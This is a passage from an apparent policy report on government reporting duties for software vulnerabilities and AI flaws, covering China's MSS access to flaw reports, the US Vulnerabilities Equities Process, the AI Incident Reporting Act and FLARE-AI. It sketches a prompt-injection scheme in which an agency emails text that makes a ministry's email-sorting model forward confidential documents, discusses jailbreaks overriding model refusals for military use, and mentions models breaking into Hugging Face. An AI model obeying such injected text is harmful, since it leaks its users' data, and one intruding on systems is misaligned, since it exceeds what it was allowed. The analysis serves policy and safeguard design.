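The MSS also runs its own vulnerability database, separate from CNCERT's, which private companies supply under membership agreements. A top-tier company must employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 vulnerabilities a year, five of them critical. The number of member companies grew from 15 in 2016 to 151 in 2023. Cary and Del Rosso added up the minimum requirements and estimate that the MSS receives at least 1,955 vulnerabilities a year this way, including 141 critical ones.

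Hacking contests are another source of vulnerabilities. In 2017 China stopped its researchers from travelling to foreign contests, where they had been winning large prizes for breaking into widely used products. It later set up its own contests, including the Tianfu Cup. Insurance Journal (2025) describes leaked chats from i-Soon, a Chinese security firm, in which employees discussed a request to the police ministry for unknown vulnerabilities found at the Tianfu Cup. Winnona DeSombre Bernsen of the Atlantic Council, who studied the chats, called the contest a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry.

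The leaked chats come closer than any regulation to showing that officials handle vulnerabilities for use in hacking, but they concern a contest, not the two-day reporting duty. The state's other sources of vulnerabilities also make it harder to measure what the duty added. Of the 103 companies that Cary and Del Rosso found on MIIT's membership lists, 48 also supply the MSS database, so the MSS could learn of a flaw from the company that found it without seeing the report to MIIT.

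### Late entries in the MSS database

Four years before the reporting duty began, Moriuchi and Ladd (2017) looked for signs of interference in the MSS database. Their study for the security company Recorded Future, *China's Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications*, compared the database's publication dates with those of the American National Vulnerability Database. On average, the Chinese database listed a vulnerability 13 days after public disclosure, compared with 33 days for the American one. Moriuchi and Ladd therefore concentrated on the vulnerabilities that the Chinese database listed unusually late.

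Among 17,940 vulnerabilities disclosed over two years, Moriuchi and Ladd found 268 that the American database had published within six days and the Chinese database had published only after more than 28 days. About 43% of these had a high severity score, compared with about a third of all vulnerabilities. The researchers calculated a 0.016% probability that a difference this large would arise by chance.

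One late entry, for a flaw in Microsoft Office, appeared in the Chinese database 57 days after the flaw was disclosed. In the meantime, a hacking group that researchers suspect is Chinese was using the flaw against analysts at Russian and Central Asian financial firms. The longest delay, 236 days, was for phone software made by a Shanghai company. The software secretly sent users' text messages and contacts to servers in China. Moriuchi and Ladd believe the MSS probably held back both entries, though they could not establish that it was exploiting the phone software.

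They also examined 32 vulnerabilities that malware linked to Chinese state hackers had exploited. The Chinese database was first to publish only one of these (3%), compared with 43% of vulnerabilities in general. This is weak evidence that China delayed publication to help its hackers, because the Chinese database was also first for only two of 13 vulnerabilities (15%) that hackers linked to the NSA had exploited. If it treated both groups alike, a gap at least this wide in the same direction would still appear by chance about one time in five. The American database may be quick to publish important vulnerabilities, whoever is exploiting them. The Chinese database also published 30 of the 32 within six days, which would have given Chinese hackers little extra time.

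All the vulnerabilities in the study were already public. A late entry might have kept some Chinese readers uninformed, but the targets in Russia and Central Asia could have learned of the Office flaw elsewhere. The study is fairly good evidence that an intelligence agency interfered with a public warning service, but much weaker evidence about what happens to confidential reports. According to Cary and Del Rosso, the MSS removed historical data from the database's website after the study came out, which at least suggests that the findings embarrassed it.

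### Microsoft's claim and the missing proof

In November 2022, Microsoft reported that Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days, vulnerabilities that have no fix yet, and called the 2021 rules a likely cause. The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022) described this as a sign that early fears about the rules had probably come true. Cary and Del Rosso also cite Microsoft's report to support their argument, but warn that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend.

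The timing is consistent with the state using reported flaws, but attacks could also have risen because the contests and the MSS's member companies were finding more vulnerabilities, or because victims were getting better at noticing attacks. To show that the state had diverted a particular report, an investigator would need to know when the company filed it, which is recorded in a database that foreigners cannot open, and when state hackers first used the flaw. The investigator would also have to rule out that the hackers had found the flaw themselves, which can happen, since Calif and OpenAI reported the same PHP flaw on the same day.

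None of these studies links a report under the 2021 rules to a specific attack. But they show that an intelligence office has access to a database that MIIT must supply with reports, and the MSS has probably taken advantage of this at least once.

China presents the system as defensive. CNCERT's database is meant to help protect networks in China and abroad, and one of MIIT's databases has a team that helps app makers repair their products. Cary and Del Rosso accept that the platform probably improves Chinese security. Security companies can learn to detect an attack before there is a patch if they have access to the reports, which Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm. When they asked CNCERT for comment, it referred them to its press-release page. Reports collected for defense can still be diverted to attacks, since one agency can use a report to write a detection rule while another uses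 it to write an attack.

### How the United States decides whether to keep a flaw

The United States has no general duty to report software vulnerabilities, but its agencies find and acquire them too. *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines* (Uren, 2025) describes an Atlantic Council report that urges the country to strengthen its exploit development to stay competitive with China.

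Agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to keep a vulnerability secret. The government published the charter for this process in November 2017, after the loss of classified hacking tools that, according to The Washington Times (2017), others then used in large attacks. The process begins when an agency learns of a newly discovered vulnerability that is not publicly known. According to the law firm Wiley's *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws*, the agency submits a description, the products affected and a recommendation. The NSA serves as the secretariat that receives the submission, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes*.

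Government departments then weigh the benefit of telling the maker, who can prepare a fix, against the value of keeping the flaw secret for use in intelligence or other operations. The White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using the vulnerability. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) recounts that Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, defended keeping some flaws for use against highly capable adversaries who might otherwise go undetected.

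This process would be a poor safeguard for mandatory reports. It is designed mainly to decide whether the government should tell the maker about a flaw, but a maker that has filed a report already knows. A policy of telling the maker does not settle the more important question of whether an agency may exploit the flaw until the fix is ready. The process would also cover only some AI findings. A severe jailbreak might count as a vulnerability in an information system, but a model's ability to design a weapon would not, so an agency could use a report about that ability without going through the process.

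### What the AI Incident Reporting Act would allow

As introduced in the US House of Representatives, the AI Incident Reporting Act would send reports to a civilian official, the secretary of commerce. But the secretary could share them with other agencies, including intelligence and law enforcement, "where appropriate and consistent with applicable law". The bill does not require the developer's consent or a finding that the other agency needs the report for defence.

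Agencies that receive a report would have to follow the same use restrictions as the Commerce Department. Nobody could use the report as evidence in court against the developer that filed it, and governments could not use it to regulate that developer or take enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. The bill does not restrict how agencies may use the report against anyone else.

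It also says that these restrictions do not limit any agency's use of the information to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent" a risk to national security or public safety. This clause would cover warning a hospital. An intelligence agency could argue that it also covers breaking into a foreign army's AI system, because that army is a risk to national security. Lawmakers may not have intended that reading, but the text does not exclude it.

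Outsiders would find it hard to learn how agencies used the reports, because the bill exempts the reports from freedom of information requests. The secretary would have to notify congressional leaders and the chairs of six committees, including both intelligence committees, of each report within 30 days, or within 48 hours if the risk is imminent or ongoing. But the secretary wouldn't have to tell them which agencies received the report or what those agencies did with it.

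The FRONTIER Act's supporters put more weight on civilian control. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the Act's sponsors, wants AI governance in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

### The Pentagon official designing the White House process

The White House chose Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, to design its own reporting process. Michael is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is its chair. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, notes that the task force has no statutory authority.

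Whoever designs the reporting process need not receive the reports, so Michael could still recommend a civilian recipient and strict limits on use. The task force began its 120 days of work on 15 October 2026, which gives it until mid-February 2027. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026), an opinion article published on 3 December, still listed incident reporting among the matters the task force had to settle.

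The Pentagon has its own interest in what developers would report. It buys AI models, and in early 2026 Michael publicly argued its side of a dispute with Anthropic, which refuses to let the military use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, relayed a report that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model even though the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk. If a developer has trained a model to refuse certain military work, a reported jailbreak could show the military how to make the model do it anyway.

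### What a state could gain from AI reports

| Report | Possible state use | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Getting a model to do work it refuses; attacking foreign organisations that use the same model | Until the developer blocks it, or indefinitely for open-weight models |
| Method of drawing out a capability | Getting more out of models the state already has | Until newer models no longer need the method |
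| Measure of a developer's progress | Choosing whom to spy on, what to copy and how quickly to prepare | Until the next generation of models |

A jailbreak is more useful to some states than to others. An American agency may be able to ask a developer for a version of its model with fewer refusals, and would then have little need to jailbreak the ordinary one. A government without advanced models of its own would gain much more, because a jailbreak of an American model could give it skilled help with writing malware. Such a government would therefore have reason to steal a collection of jailbreaks held in Washington, even if no American agency wanted to use it. Cary and Del Rosso made a similar point about software when they advised the United States against copying China's shared database, which they expected foreign intelligence services to target.

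Jailbreaks could also help with spying. Suppose a foreign ministry uses a commercial model to sort its email. An intelligence agency that has a text that makes the model ignore its instructions could email that text to the ministry and try to get the model to forward confidential documents. This resembles the ordinary use of a software vulnerability, and the developer could end it by blocking the text.

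Reporting a method of drawing out a capability would be harder to undo. A developer might discover that its model can find flaws in power-grid software only when given specific tools and a specific series of hints. If the report includes the tools and hints, an agency can try them on other models, including open-weight models it runs itself. No patch would stop this, and nobody outside the agency would see it happen, whereas a company attacked by state hackers can at least find traces on its own network. The NSA has reportedly sought a "first look" at new findings in cryptography, which could give it reports of this kind before anyone else.

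A measure of progress can be valuable even without technical detail. If a foreign intelligence service learned from a report that one company's model could greatly speed up AI research, it would know which company's weights to steal. Lawful recipients have national interests too. American developers send incident reports to the EU's AI Office, and European governments would like their own companies to catch up.

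### Why defence agencies want the reports

Defence agencies can assess some flaws better than a commerce department can. They may recognise a jailbreak from an attack that a foreign group has already carried out, and they employ people with the clearances to judge whether a model's advice on a nuclear weapon is correct. Few civilian offices could have assessed the encryption weaknesses as well as the NSA.

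Governments also have systems and people to protect. The military uses AI itself, and Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* describes a draft proposal for a Pentagon programme to track and repair weaknesses that could affect missions or make AI systems act without authorisation. Michael has said that if the government could examine the most dangerous models for 30 days, it might find vulnerable systems in electricity grids and public hospitals, according to Military Times' *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (2026).

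A strict separation of defence from offence could hinder this work. Someone has to try a jailbreak on a military system to find out whether it threatens that system. An agency may also need to enter an attacker's server to learn who the victims are, and Joyce's argument for keeping some flaws rests on cases like that.

These are good reasons to let specialists examine particular reports, but they do not justify giving intelligence agencies every report by default or letting them use the contents for any national security purpose. The Commerce Department could ask the NSA to assess a cryptographic finding, on the condition that the NSA use it only to protect systems, and could withhold the quarterly progress summaries.

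### What each safeguard would stop

| Safeguard | What it would stop | What it would miss | In the AI Incident Reporting Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian recipient | Automatic access by military and intelligence agencies | Later sharing with them | Yes, but with broad sharing |
| Ban on offensive use | Open, authorised diversion | Secret violations and claims of independent discovery | No |
| Minimal detail | Reuse of jailbreaks and methods, by officials or thieves | Use of progress measures | No, it asks for "a detailed description" |
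| Logged access | Anonymous reading of reports | What readers do afterwards | No |
| Outside audit | Long-running diversion that leaves records | Diversion before the audit, or outside the records | No, though congressional leaders learn of each report |

In China, flaw reports go to MIIT, a civilian industry ministry, but the intelligence office still gets access to them through CNCERT's partners. A law that names a civilian agency as the recipient therefore also has to control how reports are shared afterward, for example by requiring a written defensive reason each time.

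A ban on offensive use would give officials a legal ground to refuse an improper request and inspectors a rule to enforce. But an agency caught using a reported flaw could say that its own staff found it. Access logs would help to test that claim, which is plausible if nobody in the hacking unit opened the report and less plausible if someone opened it a week before the attack. The logs would have to be stored where the agency could not edit them.

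Auditors could also look for patterns across many reports. Suppose companies report 1,000 software vulnerabilities a year, and state hackers normally find and exploit 1% of such flaws independently before they are fixed. Auditors would expect about ten cases. If they found 20, the probability of at least that many occurring by chance would be about 0.3%, which would justify an investigation even if no single case proved anything. With only 20 AI reports a year and the same 1% rate, they would expect 0.2 cases. At least one case would occur by chance in about 18% of years, so a single case would be very weak evidence. Auditors of AI reports would have to rely on logs, interviews and the agencies' own operational records, which only people with high security clearances can see.

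Semafor reports that the White House does not plan to publish details of its framework for testing the cyber risks of advanced AI models, and that AI safety advocates have criticised the secrecy.

Minimal detail is the only one of the five safeguards that doesn't depend on the receiving government's honesty, because an agency can't misuse an input it never received. A developer could send a short notice and keep the jailbreak itself on its own systems. Officials who needed the text to protect someone could view it there, and the developer would have its own record of who had looked. This would be slower in an emergency, and officials would depend on the developer to show them everything relevant. Minimal detail also wouldn't protect progress measures, since a report that left out the measure would have no content. The law would have to protect those by limiting who receives the report and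 what they may do with it.

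## How reporting duties affect the people who find flaws

Someone who finds a flaw has a reason not to report it if they think a government will exploit the report. Software makers depend heavily on outsiders to find flaws, and many of the most productive finders are Chinese. On one bug-bounty platform, which pays people for reporting flaws, Chinese researchers earned about $4.2 million from American companies in 2021, a tenth of the total. If China's 2021 rules had stopped these people from reporting flaws to foreign companies, software everywhere would have become less secure. Researchers have found only weak signs of such an effect.

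### What vendors' credits show

When a software maker publishes a fix, it usually names whoever reported the flaw. The Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* examined about 24,000 such records from five companies and counted those that credited a Chinese organisation. It looked for a drop in that count at three dates: July 2020, when a draft law first made the reporting duty public; July 2021, when the ministries issued the rules; and September 2021, when the rules took effect.

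| Vendor | Records | Credits to Chinese organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 14,740 | No significant change linked to the rules |
| Microsoft | 4,355 | Fell from 59 in June 2020 to 11 in July 2020 and stayed near that level |
| Red Hat | 3,307 | Fell sharply by April 2017, then began to recover in August 2020 |
| VMware | 1,363 | No significant change linked to the rules |
| F5 | 335 | None at any time |

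Only Microsoft's drop coincides with one of the three dates. To test that drop, the Council used a statistical model that predicted Chinese credits from their earlier pattern and the number of credits to everyone else. The model predicted about 27 a month after June 2020. The actual average was about 11, or 61% lower, with a 95% interval of 37% to 86%. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the result does not show which event caused the drop.

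The reporting duty probably had little effect on the fixes Microsoft published in July 2020. The draft law appeared on 2 July, and Microsoft published the fixes on 14 July. Finders had probably reported most of those flaws weeks or months earlier, before they could have read the draft.

A better candidate is an American trade restriction. On 5 June 2020 the US Commerce Department put Qihoo 360, a Chinese security company, on its Entity List, which limits trade with named foreign organisations. Qihoo had found more flaws in Microsoft's software than all other Chinese companies combined.

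| Company | Microsoft credits before July 2020 | From July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Qihoo 360 | 691 | 11 |
| Tencent | 190 | 11 |
| Baidu | 30 | 3 |
| Alibaba | 25 | 5 |
| All other Chinese companies | 154 | 200 |

These are totals, not monthly rates, but they show that the smaller companies kept reporting. Tencent's credits dropped a few months after Qihoo's, while Baidu's and Alibaba's had stopped around early 2019. If fear of the new duty had caused these declines, the companies should have stopped at about the same time.

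Microsoft may have received some of Qihoo's reports without crediting the company. For about five months after June 2020, Microsoft published more flaws without naming a Chinese organisation, and the increase was about as large as the drop in Chinese credits. The Council suggests that Microsoft was still fixing flaws Qihoo had reported earlier but had stopped naming the company. Or Chinese finders may have begun asking for anonymity. Total reports to Microsoft fell once this increase ended, so some reports may then have been lost, not just uncredited.

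The Council also considered Microsoft's cuts to its bounties in April and July 2020, but these explain little of why Qihoo stopped reporting flaws. About three-quarters of Qihoo's recent findings were flaws that let a user gain more rights on a computer than intended. Other companies kept reporting that type after the cuts, and Qihoo stopped reporting the other types too.

The study can rule out a sudden collapse better than it can measure a slow decline. Its Microsoft model covers about 20 months after June 2020, only about six of them after the duty took effect. Since makers publish flaws only after fixing them, many of the credits in those six months must have been for earlier reports. The Council itself warned that an effect might appear later.

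The security company Duo reported that at least one foreign company told Cary and Del Rosso, for their 2023 study, that it had seen a "significant decrease" in flaws reported from China. The company gave no figures, and the people who stopped reporting may have had reasons other than the reporting duty. By then, many Chinese security firms had agreed to supply the Ministry of State Security with a minimum number of vulnerabilities each year, and a firm that needs flaws to meet its quota may be slower to report them to a foreign software maker.

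### Alibaba and Log4j

The best-known case of someone getting into trouble after finding a flaw involves Log4j, a free component that programmers use to record what their software is doing. On 24 November 2021, Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba's cloud security team privately emailed the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j, about a flaw that let attackers take over servers. By 9 December, Chen had written again to warn that people were discussing the flaw in security forums. By some estimates, a tenth of the world's digital systems were vulnerable.

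Chen had followed coordinated disclosure almost exactly. Later that month, China's industry ministry suspended Alibaba's cloud business for six months from a partnership that shares threat information, because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry.

An anonymous source told the Atlantic Council that the ministry had probably relied on a clause in Alibaba's contract, not on the 2021 rules. Alibaba was also in other disputes with the government at the time, which may have made the ministry less forgiving. The legal basis may not matter to other researchers, who saw a company report a dangerous flaw to the people who could fix it and lose a government partnership for doing so. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated Log4j, feared that the case would deter others from coordinated disclosure.

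China's foreign ministry rejects this reading. A spokesperson said the regulations "explicitly support" giving vulnerability information directly to makers, including foreign ones (Insurance Journal). The text of the rules supports this, but Alibaba got into trouble for failing to tell the industry ministry about a flaw, not for telling Apache. The rules also don't specify how closely a researcher must work with a provider before the provider's two-day duty applies. A cautious researcher could report every flaw to the industry ministry or avoid looking for flaws in foreign products.

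### Chinese teams and foreign hacking contests

China had restricted its researchers more directly three years before it introduced the reporting duty. Pwn2Own, an international contest, passes the flaws contestants find to the makers of the products. Chinese companies won its overall title, introduced in 2016, every time they took part.

In 2017 Zhou Hongyi, the founder of Qihoo 360, said publicly that vulnerabilities found by Chinese experts should stay in China. No Chinese teams competed in 2018 at Pwn2Own, an international hacking contest. A regulation that year required participants in China's own contests, such as the Tianfu Cup, to report their findings to the government first. Insurance Journal describes an early sign that such findings could be used in attacks. In 2019 Google reported that a flaw shown at the first Tianfu Cup closely resembled one used in a hacking campaign against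 Uyghurs, a persecuted minority in China.

The contest ban had an obvious effect, since the teams that had been winning disappeared within a year. It also makes the effect of the reporting duty harder to assess. Microsoft stopped crediting Baidu and Alibaba for finding flaws roughly a year after the ban, before the duty was public. A comparison of the years before and after 2021 may therefore measure the last stage of a withdrawal that began in 2018.

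### Three ways a law can deter finders

China's measures could discourage people who find flaws in three ways. They might fear punishment for telling only the maker, lose the option of publishing if the maker does nothing, or expect the state to misuse their reports. The table shows which of these deterrents the European law and the broadest American bill contain.

| Deterrent | China | EU Cyber Resilience Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
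|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment for telling only the maker | Not for independent researchers under the rules, but the ministry penalised Alibaba | None | None |
| Limits on publication | Yes | None in the reporting articles | None |
| Fear of misuse by the state | Well founded, because an intelligence office can get data from a database that receives the reports | Limited, because most finders' reports never reach the state | Moderate, because the state would receive unexploited weaknesses and could share them with intelligence agencies |

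The FRONTIER Act and the proposed voluntary database of AI flaws also would not require outsiders who find flaws to report them. Western lawmakers have avoided the deterrents that are easiest to see in the text of a law, so the experience of Alibaba and the contest teams provides little evidence of how Western laws will work.

Researchers' fear that governments will misuse the flaws they find is harder to avoid, and it depends on what triggers the duty to report. Under the final EU law, a researcher's report normally stays with the manufacturer unless a malicious actor has exploited the flaw. The law therefore gives researchers little reason for the silence that its critics predicted in 2023. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, a researcher who privately told a developer about a jailbreak that gives serious help with biological weapons could start the developer's seven-day reporting deadline.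 The jailbreak might then reach an intelligence agency without the researcher's consent.

A researcher who objected to governments receiving a jailbreak could keep it quiet, or could publish it at once so that no government had it to itself. Either would be worse for the public than disclosing it privately to the developer. Nobody has measured how many AI researchers would react this way. Letting developers leave the input that triggers the jailbreak out of their reports would also reduce this risk.

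The duty could also help people who find flaws, because companies sometimes ignore outsiders' reports. A credible report would give a developer grounds for a "reasonable belief" that something reportable had occurred, and ignoring it could cost the developer up to $2 million a day. This might give American researchers a new way to put pressure on slow companies, whereas Chinese researchers lost theirs.

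### Outside researchers and the developer's permission

An outsider who wants to test a commercial chatbot usually needs an account on the developer's servers, which the developer can close, whereas anyone can download PHP and attack a copy on their own computer. Longpre and Appel point out that broad bans on "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection" in terms of service can also cover ordinary safety research. A researcher who sends a model thousands of requests for help with a weapon, to measure how often it refuses, looks much like a criminal doing the same thing.

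Open-weight models are an exception because people run them on their own machines. According to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), researchers at the University of Toronto showed in June 2026 that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads.

Software researchers faced similar legal threats before governments began to protect them. German authorities investigated a researcher who had found vulnerabilities in a political party's campaign app, and Missouri officials threatened legal action against a reporter who had discovered that a state website exposed thousands of Social Security numbers. In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that it would not charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. That promise doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account.

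Longpre and Appel therefore want developers to offer a safe harbour. A developer would publish rules for testing and promise not to take legal action against a researcher without evidence that the researcher had broken them. In 2024 Longpre and other researchers had also asked developers to promise not to suspend the accounts of good-faith researchers. This may matter more to most academics than the legal promise, since a company can close an account in seconds and rarely sues.

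They also recommend an interface that lets finders report anonymously and stay in contact while the developer reproduces and fixes the flaw, which an ordinary email address doesn't allow. Under their proposal, developers would offer bounties for safety flaws as well as security vulnerabilities.

A safe harbour has to distinguish researchers from people who will claim to be researchers after getting caught. Published rules help, for example by requiring testers to report what they find and forbidding them to read other users' data. But a person who secretly wants a working jailbreak can follow every rule during testing and misuse the result later. A developer could reasonably promise not to sue over testing that follows the rules while still limiting access to its most dangerous models.

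### What developers have adopted

By 2025 the largest developers had reporting channels, but these differed widely. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security organisations and public databases. Only three, including Anthropic's, let finders remain anonymous. Nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms had between seven and 53 fields.

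Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had channels for reporting flaws. Even someone who knew which company to contact could be unsure which form to use, because a developer may take reports of security vulnerabilities, harmful content and other flaws at separate addresses. Google listed four kinds of attack through prompts but accepted reports of only three in its vulnerability programme.

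FLARE-AI is also the name of the free reporting tool that Longpre and colleagues built after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It works in these steps:

1. The finder answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material.
2. The form then asks only the questions that fit the case. Six fields are required, and a finder who wants to give more detail can fill in up to 30.
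3. The tool produces a report that both people and computers can read, without storing a copy or asking who the finder is.
4. The finder keeps the report or sends it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases.

The question about child abuse material concerns the risk of prosecution, which only lawmakers or prosecutors can rule out, even if a company promises not to sue. Possessing such images can be a crime even for someone documenting a flaw in an image generator, so the tool does not accept the report and shows finders which authorities to contact.

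Several organisations have committed to receiving reports through FLARE-AI. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had found earlier, but the tool's builders have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. With FLARE-AI, a finder no longer has to fill in five forms to notify five affected companies. It also makes it easy to send a dangerous jailbreak to many recipients at once, any of whom could leak it. It does not prevent a developer from closing the finder's account, and its builders still call safe harbours "essential".

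Developers have done more to share information among themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. How they use the agreement is unclear, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass outsiders' flaw reports to competitors.

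### Why a developer might prefer not to know

Employees find many of the most serious failures, and they find more when their employer tells them to look. After OpenAI admitted in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, other developers quickly found that their own records already contained evidence of similar incidents that nobody had noticed or disclosed, as Matias and Zhang point out.

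Most reporting duties begin when a developer knows of a failure, and this can make looking for one a bad investment. Suppose a search costs c and has probability p of finding something reportable. If it does, early repair saves the developer b, but the report costs it r in legal fees, lawsuits and bad publicity. The expected gain from searching is:

p(b − r) − c

The table uses invented figures: a search that costs $200,000, a 10% chance of finding a failure, and a saving of $5 million from early repair.

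| Situation | Cost of reporting | Expected gain from searching |
|---|---|---|
| No duty to report | $0 | $300,000 |
| Duty, no protection | $4 million | −$100,000 |
| Duty, with protection that removes most of the cost | $1 million | $200,000 |

In the second row, the developer cancels the search because of a law meant to inform the government, and neither the developer nor the government learns about the failure. A company can also reach this outcome without deciding to. Its lawyers may advise engineers to discuss odd behaviour by phone, or managers may not ask for a test whose result they would have to report.

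The AI Incident Reporting Act partly avoids this for behaviour, because its exclusion for tests means a developer can try to provoke deception and usually not have to report the result. But the exclusion does not apply to capabilities. A developer that finds its model can help make a nerve agent has something to report, while one that never tests for this can say it had no reasonable belief that the model could help.

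A developer can also learn of flaws from outside researchers, which gives it a reason to keep them away. It could close the accounts of people who test its models, or make its reporting form hard to find, so that fewer reports start the seven-day deadline. A reporting duty without a safe harbour might leave outside researchers worse off than no duty would.

Outside finders with a safe harbour would make hiding failures less attractive to developers. If an outsider is likely to discover a failure anyway, the developer gains more by finding it first, so b is larger. In the example, the search pays for itself again once early repair saves more than $6 million, even without protection.

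Prosecutors could add to the pressure on companies to look for flaws. On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) published guidance on how prosecutors will judge compliance programmes at companies that develop or use AI. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the guidance cites a White House accord under which firms should detect problems quickly and fix them. A company that had avoided looking could do badly by that standard. But the department said that it would not be a "general regulator" of AI, so the guidance matters mainly when a crime may have occurred, and most of the failures that a reporting law would cover are not crimes.

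### Protecting companies that report

Other industries make reporting less risky by promising people who report protection from punishment. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy (2025)* notes that aviation schemes offer limited immunity from enforcement to encourage people to report safety problems, and that some reporting systems accept anonymous or confidential reports.

AI developers have had mixed experiences with disclosing problems, and a company that never searches for problems has none to disclose. Stan reports that after Anthropic told the government about its model's visa applications, the White House task force warned the industry that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

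The task force may since have changed its approach. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software company Emergent, says that in November the task force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for AI companies that report critical incidents. Such advice would not bind courts or state governments, and a developer could not be sure how agencies would treat its report after the 12 months ended.

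The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives, would keep courts and regulators from using a report against the developer that filed it. It would also stop anyone from demanding a copy in a lawsuit against that developer. The same would apply to material the developer created solely to prepare the report. The developer would not lose its trade secrets or the confidentiality of its lawyers' advice by filing.

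The bill's protection covers what a company reports to the government, but generally not the company's underlying records. Test logs, engineers' messages and internal analyses usually exist for other purposes, so an injured person could still demand them in court. That keeps companies answerable, but it also means that cautious lawyers will keep telling engineers not to write things down.

The bill also protects only the developer, not an outside researcher who reports a flaw or an employee who warns the government because managers have decided not to file a report.

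### Whether protection weakens accountability

Critics can object that a company should not escape the consequences of a dangerous failure by reporting it to the government. This objection is especially strong in the United States, where the White House reportedly prefers lawsuits to new rules as the way to keep AI safe (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Experts already doubt that American law makes anyone liable when an AI agent acts on its own. Keeping the company's report, the most informative document, out of court would make such cases even harder.

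The bill partly addresses this. A developer remains liable for the underlying failure if someone can prove it with information "obtained independently of the report". If an AI agent damaged a hospital's systems, for example, the hospital could sue, obtain the developer's logs and prove the failure without the report.

But the hospital first has to know whose agent it was. The bill keeps reports from the public and does not require developers to tell victims. A developer could report an intrusion to the secretary of commerce, receive the bill's protection and leave the victim to work out what happened. Lawmakers could fix this by protecting only developers who promptly notify anyone the failure harmed.

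Under the ban on regulatory use, if a report showed that a developer could not control its model, officials could not use it to impose stricter rules on that developer. But the bill's exception for preventing risks to national security or public safety might allow those same rules. If the exception is read narrowly, officials cannot act on what they have learned, while a broad reading gives developers little protection from regulators, so careful ones will report as guardedly as before.

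GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends combining stricter duties with pilot safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. Developers would have to report near misses and failures during training and internal use, preserve specified data, and fix what went wrong. Independent investigators would examine the most serious cases. Kara notes that Californian officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report, and that the public has learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by companies and government evaluators.

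These recommendations depend on each other. Requiring developers to report near misses as well gives them more reason not to look for problems, unless reporting one is little burden. Protection alone would let a developer describe an incident in its own words and keep everything else private, but an investigator with access to preserved logs could check the account. The House bill leaves lawyers free to advise engineers not to create records, and a requirement to keep data would stop engineers from following that advice for any record the law requires.

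An independent investigation restores some of the risk of reporting that protection removes, since its findings could embarrass the company or help people sue it. Kara would limit such investigations to sufficiently serious events, so reporting most near misses would carry no added risk. No government has tried combining protection with independent investigation for AI. Officials could test the combination in a pilot by comparing developers' reports with failures that outsiders had found independently. If the share of those failures that developers had already reported did not rise, the government would be giving up some of its power to punish developers and learning little in return.

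## What the receiving agency needs in order to act

A report is useful only after someone at the agency has read it, decided whether it is right and contacted the people who can act on it. The table lists the work involved.

| Step | What the agency does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Secure intake | Accepts the report, confirms who sent it and protects it from thieves | An encrypted platform, identity checks, staff on call |
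| Removing duplicates | Matches the report with others about the same flaw | Searchable records and standard product names |
| Checking | Reproduces the flaw or examines the evidence for it | Engineers, a copy of the product, isolated computers |
| Ranking | Judges how much harm the flaw could do and how soon | Scoring rules and knowledge of current attacks |
| Warning others | Tells the companies or people at risk, without helping attackers | Up-to-date contacts, clear writers, legal authority to share |
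| Following up | Finds out whether the maker has fixed the flaw and users have installed the fix | Case managers, and sometimes power to demand answers |
| Feedback | Tells the reporter what happened and asks for missing details | A named contact and a case number |

The US National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs, shows how hard even part of this work is. Its analysts take public records from the CVE list and add a severity score, the type of weakness, the affected products and references, which NIST calls enrichment. Companies feed the results into software they use to decide what to patch. NIST has been behind since February 2024, even though its job is easier than that of an agency receiving confidential reports. The records arrive in a standard format, and nobody has to keep them secret.

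### How the American database fell behind

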